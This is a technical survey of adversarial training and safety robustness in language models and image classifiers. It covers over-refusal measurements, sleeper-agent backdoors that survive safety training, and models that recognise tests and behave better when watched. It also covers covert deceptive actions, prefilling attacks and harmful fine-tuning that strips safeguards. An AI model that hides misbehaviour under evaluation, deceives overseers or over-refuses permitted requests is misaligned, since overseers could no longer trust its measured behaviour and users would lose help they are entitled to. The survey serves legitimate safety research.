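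The table above follows one model as its training changes, and it shows a clear trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. A correlation across models doesn't rule this out, because it compares different training data and methods, and some developers are better at both. Hu and colleagues also found the trade-off when the standard method and their own each lowered Llama-3 8B's compliance rate on XSTest, another benchmark for over-refusal, from 66% to 46%.

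Absolute figures are hard to compare across studies. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the same Llama-3 8B refused only 4.22% of requests on XSTest, which is difficult to reconcile with a compliance rate of 66% unless the two studies count refusals differently. XSTest can also end up in the training data, which partly explains why one defence that Hu and colleagues tested scored well on it. Developers therefore have to keep harmless test requests out of the training data as carefully as they do test attacks.

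Larger and more recent models still over-refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. This setting is unusual, so the rate in everyday conversation may be quite different. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also over-refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that one existing safety method made such models refuse many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too.

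A single number can combine both errors. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research questions, uses Youden's $J$:

$$J = P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{dangerous}) - P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})$$

A perfect model has a $J$ of 1, and a model that refuses everything has a $J$ of 0. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in the comparison but a $J$ close to zero, so it was hardly more likely to refuse the dangerous questions than the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had the better $J$, so ranking these models by refusal rate would put them in the wrong order.

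### Good behaviour only where the model recognises the pattern

The opposite mistake is to learn too little. Suppose a developer finds several of the inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains it to behave correctly on them. The corrections fit both the rule "never do this" and the narrower rule "don't do this on inputs like these". A model that learned the narrower rule would pass any test that resembles the training.

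In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues created an extreme case by training language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the input and to behave normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment can't show how often something similar arises by itself, but it does show that adversarial training can lower the measured failure rate without removing the failure.

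A model can recognise that it is being tested. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

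The effect on measurement is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the share of test cases that the model recognises as a test, $a_1$ its failure rate on those cases, and $a_0$ its failure rate on the others. The test then gives

$$A_{\text{test}} = r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0.$$

A model might fail 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises $r$, the share of tests it recognises, from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured failure rate falls from 16.2% to 4.8%. That is a 70% reduction, but the model would fail about as often as before in real use.

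OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information, fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But OpenAI warns that the model may also have become better at recognising tests, so part of the 30-fold reduction may not carry over to real use.

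Anthropic tried to separate the two effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model remarked on being tested about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well after noticing. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting that a scenario was fake, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic thinks the model probably wasn't trying to fool anyone and that noticing a test may simply remind it of its ethical principles, though the motive makes no difference for measurement.

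Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared a test of whether models respect warnings with roughly similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

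The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they identified it as a test of resisting malicious planted instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the real warning for an attack. That mistake would be a natural side effect of training against prompt injection, though the figures alone can't establish the cause. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test ranked them fairly well, but its scores didn't match their actual success rates.

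This problem is growing. OpenAI found in March 2026 that its models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as training for general capabilities went on, so a model can get better at recognising tests without being trained to do so. Using tasks from real use doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer has to simulate the responses of the tools the model calls, and a capable model can notice inconsistencies in those responses.

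Recognition is also getting harder to detect. Researchers often look for it in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) added evidence from its own testing of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee these systems, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening. So $r$ is probably rising while developers' estimates of it become less reliable.

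## Why learning to be robust needs more data

Models stay vulnerable after adversarial training partly because of the task itself. For some kinds of data, every learner, whatever its algorithm, provably needs many more examples to resist attacks than to do well on ordinary inputs. For other data, a learner of the right form doesn't need the extra examples. Most of the evidence about which case applies comes from image classifiers and dates from 2018 to 2024.

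### Two overlapping clouds of points

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved the central result for a very simple kind of data. There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\theta$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know, $g$ is random noise that is independent for each number, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The two classes therefore form clouds of points around $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The numbers in $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At this noise level any single number says very little about the class, but all $d$ together identify it well. An attacker may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants, the results are:

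- One training example is enough for an error of at most 1% on ordinary inputs.
- About $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for an error of at most 1% under attack, for $\varepsilon$ up to ¼. (If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough.)
- With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost 50%, which is no better than guessing. This is an average over problems in which $\theta$ is itself random.

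For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension, while ordinary accuracy needs only one example. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 input values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55. This figure leaves out the constants and $\varepsilon^2$, so it shows how fast the requirement grows but doesn't predict how many examples would be enough.

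Suppose, for example, that $d$ is 3,072, every number in $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 4. A simple learner multiplies its one training example by the label and uses the result as weights. It then classifies a new point by whether the weighted sum of the point's numbers is positive. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in the new point, so it largely cancels out in the weighted sum. The learner typically misclassifies fewer than one new point in 1,000.

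Now suppose an attacker changes each number by 0.5, an eighth of the noise. This is twice the theorem's limit, chosen to make the effect easy to see. The attacker moves every number against the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling, and the learner misclassifies about 98% of points. Averaging eight training examples makes the weights accurate enough to reduce this to about 1%.

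The lower limit holds for every algorithm, so its proof can't rely on weighted sums and instead starts from what can be inferred about $\theta$ from the $n$ training examples. When $n$ is small, noise dominates, and the best estimate of each number in $\theta$ is close to zero. These estimates form a list $z$. Given only the training data, new examples of class +1 come from a cloud centred on $z$, and those of class −1 come from a cloud of the same shape centred on $-z$. If every number in $z$ is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $z$ from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. Both clouds are then centred at zero and coincide, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

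The entries of $z$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. Setting the largest equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. Since $\sigma^2$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, substituting it gives the limit in the theorem.

Here $n$ is the number of separate training examples. A program can make any number of attacked copies of each one, but it computes them from data the learner already has, so they add no information about $\theta$. In this model, searching harder for attacks on the same examples can't replace collecting new ones.

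### Data on which the gap disappears

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a second kind of data, in which every number in an example is either +1 or −1. Each class has a pattern of these numbers, and each number in an example matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. As with the first kind of data, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a learner that can only use a weighted sum needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to resist attacks. A learner that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 needs only one example for both, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. For example, if an attacker changes a 1 to 0.2, rounding turns it back into a 1.

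The cloud data causes the gap for every learner, but with the two-valued numbers the gap arises only because the learner is restricted to weighted sums.

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of three collections of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographed house numbers). In all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. SVHN is large enough to show both kinds of accuracy levelling off, and ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, a network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise.

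MNIST images are almost purely black and white, like the two-valued data, and the network trained on them reached about 90% accuracy under attack. When Schmidt and colleagues built a fixed rounding step into the network, it needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned to round by itself, so the step helped by giving it a better starting assumption. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours vary continuously.

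These experiments show a gap for the networks of the time, but they can't show how much of that gap every learner would face. Even without an attacker, a network's design can enormously change how much data it needs. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) give an example in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position, so it learns nothing about positions that were zero in every training example, and it needs at least $d/2$ examples to do well. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so a fixed number of examples is enough for tasks of this kind, however large $d$ is.

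### When no single rule in the class is enough

More data may not help if the learner has to choose from the wrong set of rules. This set is called the hypothesis class, and for a neural network it contains every behaviour that some setting of the parameters can produce. A proper learner always outputs a rule from the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several rules. Proper learning is enough for ordinary accuracy, because any learnable class can be learned by choosing the rule in it that makes the fewest mistakes on a large enough training set.

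In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class that is very easy to learn in the ordinary sense, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of how rich a class is) of 1. They proved that no proper learner, meaning one that must choose its rule from the class, can guarantee a low error under attack on this class, however many examples it gets, even when some rule in the class resists every attack.

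In a chatbot version of the construction, a developer must choose one of many finished chatbots. All of them handle plainly worded requests correctly, so plain requests don't help with the choice. Each one fails on a few odd wordings of some requests, and no two fail on the same wording. The developer can attack the candidates on the requests seen so far and reject those that fail, but the rest may fail on odd wordings of requests that haven't come up yet. For any number of examples $m$, there is a class of this kind on which a proper learner has at least a one in seven chance of getting a failure rate above one in eight. But a majority vote of any three chatbots never fails, because at most one of them is wrong on any wording.

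Montasser and colleagues also prove that some improper learner succeeds on every class with a finite VC dimension, although it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension. Their results hold for any set of changes the attacker may make, including rewordings and shifts in brightness. They don't show that the rules available to a large neural network form one of the bad classes. A large enough network could also represent the vote of three smaller ones, though training might not find it.

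### Robust overfitting

Developers of ordinary image classifiers usually train for as long as they can, because performance on new images tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can instead worsen performance on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, a network performed best partway through training, shortly after the program first reduced the size of its updates, when it misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end, it misclassified 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. This pattern, in which the population robust risk rises while the empirical robust risk falls, is called robust overfitting.

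The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured the network's error on attacked copies of them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. For a smaller network, the version they kept had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, while the lowest test error at any point in training was 46.7%.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in algorithms. TRADES, a later method, had seemed to improve substantially on that of Mądry and colleagues, with an error of 43.4%, but that figure came from an early checkpoint of the network. With early stopping, the older method reached 43.2%.

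Rice and colleagues tried several other standard remedies, such as penalising large parameters, covering part of each image and blending pairs of images. These gave errors between 48.8% and 55.2% at the end of training, so none did as well as stopping early. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images without human labels, which reduced the error to 40.2%.

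### Images without labels and images from a generator

Unlabelled images help because robustness mostly requires a classifier's answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly, and one can train for that without knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They also prove that in the model with two clouds, the additional examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled, so the learner needs only as many labels as it would for ordinary accuracy.

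Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the others, and then runs adversarial training on everything. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack) of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES. When they trained on the same images without the adversarial step, robust accuracy was 0%, so the extra data helps only when combined with adversarial training.

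Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN training images. Training with these images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

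The unlabelled images help less if some are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues calculated that if a share $\alpha$ of them belongs to the two clouds and the rest is noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant images. If half are relevant, it needs twice as many relevant images and four times as many unlabelled images in total.

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. They varied the number of generated CIFAR-10 images and kept the amount of training the same:

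| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images, which supports the view that it comes from having too little data. Adding more images beyond that point improved this network only slightly. A larger network, trained for longer on 50 million images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Image quality also mattered. Training on a million crude images generated in five steps gave 57.8%, compared with 63.4% for a million generated in twenty steps.

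The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images, so the images it produced contained no information about the world beyond what was in the original 50,000 or in the generator's design. Adding them still raised robust accuracy by ten points on the same network. At least that part of the gap on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to how the classifier learned, and better use of the same data could close it. Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of images for such a small dataset.

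### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

How far could one get with more of everything? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 classifiers and fitted formulas to the results. With generated images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

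where $L$ is a loss that combines ordinary and attacked performance, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Further terms account for images of lower quality.

According to these formulas, the best way to use more computation is to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate. The previous record of 70.69% was set by Wang and colleagues with a network that was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% by training on more images. With more computation, a network trained on 500 million images set a new record of 73.71%.

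The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This is roughly a billion times the computation used to reach 73.71%, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond that result. It also assumes that methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on better algorithms and network designs than on scale.

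The predicted ceiling on accuracy seems to come partly from the attacked test images themselves. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. On average they got about 64% right, and they did 25 points better on the original versions. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, human accuracy is about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some attacked images no longer showed a recognisable object, and others clearly showed a different object from the one in the label. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid for these reasons. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three raters from the same team are a small basis for an exact figure, but the drop from the originals shows that the attack often changed what people see.

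The records have hardly moved since. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every classifier with the same set of attacks, the original network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and that of Carmon and colleagues scores 59.53%. In April 2026 the 73.71% from 2024 still ranked first. A later entry called MeanSparse had scored 75.28%, but stronger attacks reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leader was still a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, at 42.66%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. Better results may exist that nobody has submitted. Robust models are also still less accurate on unattacked images. The ten most robust of these models average 93.65%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

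### Which premises carry over to language

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness. They agree that robust models need more examples, but warn that most of the experiments use only images and most of the proofs use very simple artificial data, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of data.

The theorem about the two clouds doesn't carry over directly to language models. It assumes that an input is a list of numbers with independent noise and that the attacker can shift every number slightly. A prompt has no comparable dimension $d$, and changing a question to the past tense isn't a small shift in every word. The figure of 55 therefore has no counterpart for these models.

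Rounding removes the gap in the two-valued data because the attacker can't change one permitted value into another. Text also consists of separate words, but someone who rewords a request replaces valid words with other valid words, and rounding can't recover the originals. Rounding could undo the small changes to embeddings that some training methods use, but an ordinary user can't make those changes.

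The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with almost no information about $\theta$. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, before its safety training, to treat many rewordings as equivalent. This could greatly reduce the number of examples it needs, but the past-tense attack shows that it doesn't always do so.

Other parts of the argument apply beyond images. The finding that labels are mostly unnecessary extends to jailbreaks, where the model's own refusal of the same request without the jailbreak can serve as the label. It applies less well to prompt injections, where each task needs its own response. Generated prompts can serve the same purpose as generated images, but only if the generator covers the ways people actually phrase their requests.

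Invalid test cases probably matter even more for language than for images, since it is often unclear whether answering a past-tense question is a failure. The measured attack success rate might therefore never reach zero unless the model over-refuses, just as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may never reach 100%.

Language models may also need much more data to be robust, which would explain the weakness that Hu and colleagues found against ordinary-language prompts. But their comparison changed both the kind and number of training prompts. A cleaner test would repeat Schmidt and colleagues' experiment on a language model, training it on larger and larger random subsets of one collection of harmful requests and comparing how quickly it learns to refuse new requests with and without an attack.

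## Why standard training takes little from one failure

The gains from generated images showed that ordinary adversarial training leaves some of the information in its examples unused. When developers train a language model on its failures, they can waste information in at least five ways. The model may learn the wording of an attack instead of its intent. A reward may carry very little information. It carries none if every attempt gets the same score. Repetition can make the model's responses too uniform. In situations the training examples didn't cover, the model may behave as it did after pretraining, its earlier training on huge amounts of text.

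### Learning the wording instead of the intent

Suppose a very simple program describes each request with two numbers, one for wording typical of attacks and one for harmful intent. It refuses when a weighted sum of the two is positive. After the program wrongly answers a harmful request $x$, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting parameters to reduce the loss) adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights. The refusal score of any other request $x'$ then changes in proportion to

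$$x\cdot x' = x_{\text{wording}}\,x'_{\text{wording}}+x_{\text{intent}}\,x'_{\text{intent}}.$$

If the original request has a value of 3 for wording and 1 for intent, the correction raises its score by 9 + 1 = 10 units. It raises the score of a request with the same intent but none of the typical wording by only 1, and the score of a harmless request with the typical wording by 9. The correction therefore does far more to cause a needless refusal than to stop a reworded attack.

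Training on that harmless request as well would fix this. Suppose training continues until the harmless request scores at most −2 and the harmful one at least 2. The wording then contributes at most −2 to both, so the intent must contribute at least 4, and the reworded attack also scores at least 4.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that a similar formula is approximately right for a small amount of fine-tuning of a neural network, with the gradients of the network's outputs in place of $x$ and $x'$. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) makes the same distinction between wording and intent, and suggests that stock refusals add to the problem. If the same apology follows many harmful prompts, training can associate that apology with words the prompts share.

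Training can also take a shortcut by changing only how responses begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 7B before its safety training, when it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they made each response start with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1% without any training. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely. It seems to do roughly that, because the safety-trained model's word probabilities differed from the original's mainly at the first few tokens (words or word fragments).

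Changing the opening can still have a fairly precise effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested different openings on a model that had only been pretrained. Opening with an apology made the model refuse both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as a question about stopping a Python program. An opening built around "Okay" made its refusals more selective, closer to those of the fully trained versions. The model could already tell the requests apart to some extent, but whether it did so depended on the opening.

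Safety filters, separate models that check responses, can learn a shortcut too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response could make a filter classify it as harmless. Suppressing a few of the filters' internal components reduced these errors by about 79% when the phrase came at the start. The filters could still recognise genuine refusals, so they had learned more than the shortcut.

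### One score for a whole response

In reinforcement learning, the model often gets a single pass or fail for a long response. If it passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}.$$

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit on average, which it reaches when the probability of passing, $p$, is 0.5. At $p=0.01$, a pass carries 6.64 bits because it is so rare, but 99% of attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. For comparison, *bits per sample* considers supervised learning on a question with one correct answer, where showing the model that answer provides all 6.64 bits every time, about 80 times as much.

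The same figure applies at $p=0.99$, when the defender already resists almost every attack. Searching for counterexamples helps because it finds inputs on which the defender fails more often. An attack that works half the time provides one bit of information per attempt.

On long tasks, a model gets very little of this information per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits per token late in pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets its one bit, and an agent on a long task may write perhaps a million.

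The score also doesn't show where the mistake was. In the standard method, the update from one response is

$$G=\text{Adv}\times\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole response, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the change in parameters that would make it more likely, and Adv, the advantage, measures how much better than expected it scored. One number multiplies the entire change. If the assistant from the earlier example drafts three good replies and then forwards the confidential messages, a negative advantage makes the good replies less likely along with the forwarding. Over many attempts this partly evens out, because good replies also appear in successful attempts, but that takes a lot of attempts. (Some methods give feedback on individual steps or tokens instead.)

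Thinking Machines uses this equation to prove the limit on information. The direction of the update can be calculated from the model's own response, so only the advantage adds information about what the developer wants. The limit applies to this kind of update, and other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each attempt.

A shortage of bits may not explain poor learning. The halving algorithm learns quickly from as little as one bit per mistake, so a learner that uses its bits well may not need many.

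Reinforcement learning on language models also works much better than the number of bits it supplies would suggest. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and strong gains sometimes appear within ten. Supervised training on the model's own successful responses supplies far more bits but works less well. The essay speculates that rewards work better because most of the bits in a text are irrelevant to success at the task, while a reward is entirely about success.

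This is a good reason not to treat bits as a measure of learning. But it doesn't show that a model learns much from one counterexample, since each update uses many attempts. The essay also argues that reinforcement learning works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. A model that refuses a bare request may need only a small change to refuse a disguised version, but a much larger one to recognise an unfamiliar trick.

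### When every attempt gets the same score

Many developers calculate the advantage with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. The model makes $g$ attempts at the same prompt, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_g)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the update makes responses like the correct one more likely.

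If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all eight succeed. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the probability of such a group for pass-or-fail rewards as

$$(1-p)^g+p^g.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of a correct response and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight are wrong or all eight are correct is $0.99^8$ plus a negligible amount, or about 92%. The model would need about 13 groups on average, or 104 attempts, to get one it can learn from.

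| Chance of a correct response | Average information per attempt | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 bits | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the standard deviation also scales the update. The update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average over the correct responses and the average over the incorrect ones. Other things being equal, a group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses therefore produces a larger update than a group with only one correct response.

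The problem can be severe in adversarial training. When Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a defender in *CHASE*, they found that a safety-trained model may refuse a plain harmful request on every attempt and comply with a disguised one on every attempt.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's relative performance during training and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This is weak evidence that these failures caused the poor performance, because a worse model will also fail more often.

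There are several remedies. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method that replaces uniform groups with new samples and another that gives attempts non-zero advantages even when their rewards are equal. Replacing a group avoids a useless update but doesn't recover the computation used for the failed attempts. Larger groups also help, but need more computation. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups provide no training signal if the success rate is below 8.3% with eight attempts, or below 2.1% with 32, so four times as many attempts lower the threshold about fourfold. Graded scores, such as OpenAI's measure of how harmful a response is, make exact ties less common. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem altogether, but someone or something must supply the correct response.

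### Repeating a small set of examples

A developer with few counterexamples may train on each of them many times, which risks overfitting. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting in image classifiers.

In language models, repetition can also make later learning harder. Aphale and Liu trained versions of a small programming model from the Qwen family on 5,000 solved problems, with between one and about six passes through the set. With more repetition, the model solved slightly more test problems at the first attempt (18.7% instead of 15.1%), but its responses became less varied. They then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. At its best point in that training, the version with one pass solved 80.6% of test problems within ten attempts, while the version with the most passes reached 48.1%. That version's success rate on a single attempt fell to 2% during training, and at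 that rate a model learns nothing from 85% of groups.

A final test with more attempts per problem showed a much smaller difference, 59.7% against 55.3%. A larger DeepSeek model showed no comparable damage. It solved over a third of the problems on the first attempt, so most of its groups contained both successes and failures. Both models were trained to program, so measuring how much repetition harms a defender would require similar experiments on attacks.

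### Where training has no examples

Supervised fine-tuning changes a token's probability less when the model already gives that token a high probability. The gradient on the correct next token's score is proportional to 0.98 if the model gives that token a probability of 2%, but to only 0.01 if the probability is 99%. The start of a refusal may be unlikely at first, but after "I cannot fulfill", even a model without safety training gives the rest a high probability, so almost all of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

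*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves this under certain assumptions. The first update leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to those of the original model, so the next update to them is also small, and this repeats throughout training. The model therefore keeps its ability to continue a harmful response that has already begun.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against safety-trained models rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. They explain that ordinary training misses these cases because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalises what it would do after one.

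When Qi and colleagues added training responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the models became more robust to several kinds of attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. It finds that this training changes the probabilities throughout the assessment, with the largest changes near the decision.

The model may even detect the harm in its response while continuing to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through harmful responses and examined the model's internal state at that point. The further the response had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful from harmless text, but this information was not linked to the model's behaviour.

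All of this evidence concerns the later parts of a response. The same may be true of unfamiliar requests, but the evidence there is less direct. Falling back on pretraining can also help, since it is why a model that has begun to refuse usually continues to refuse.

### One example that restored refusals

Sometimes a single correction has a very broad effect. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took safety-trained models, damaged them by fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and then trained them on one refusal. It was a one-line reply to a question about bypassing security checks, and they repeated it ten times. The table shows how often each model then complied with 330 other harmful requests:

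| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

In another test, they had trained Llama to comply whenever a request contained a hidden trigger. The one refusal didn't contain the trigger, but it reduced the success rate on requests with the trigger from 92.7% to 0%.

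These results count against any general claim that a model learns little from one example, or that repeating an example leads only to memorisation. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the gradient from a safety example, which lies mostly in a few directions. The main ones are nearly opposite to those of the harmful fine-tuning, so one example can reverse most of the damage. Harmful fine-tuning can work just as quickly. Qi and colleagues raised the harmful response rate of Llama-2 7B from 1.5% to 87.9% with six updates on 100 harmful examples.

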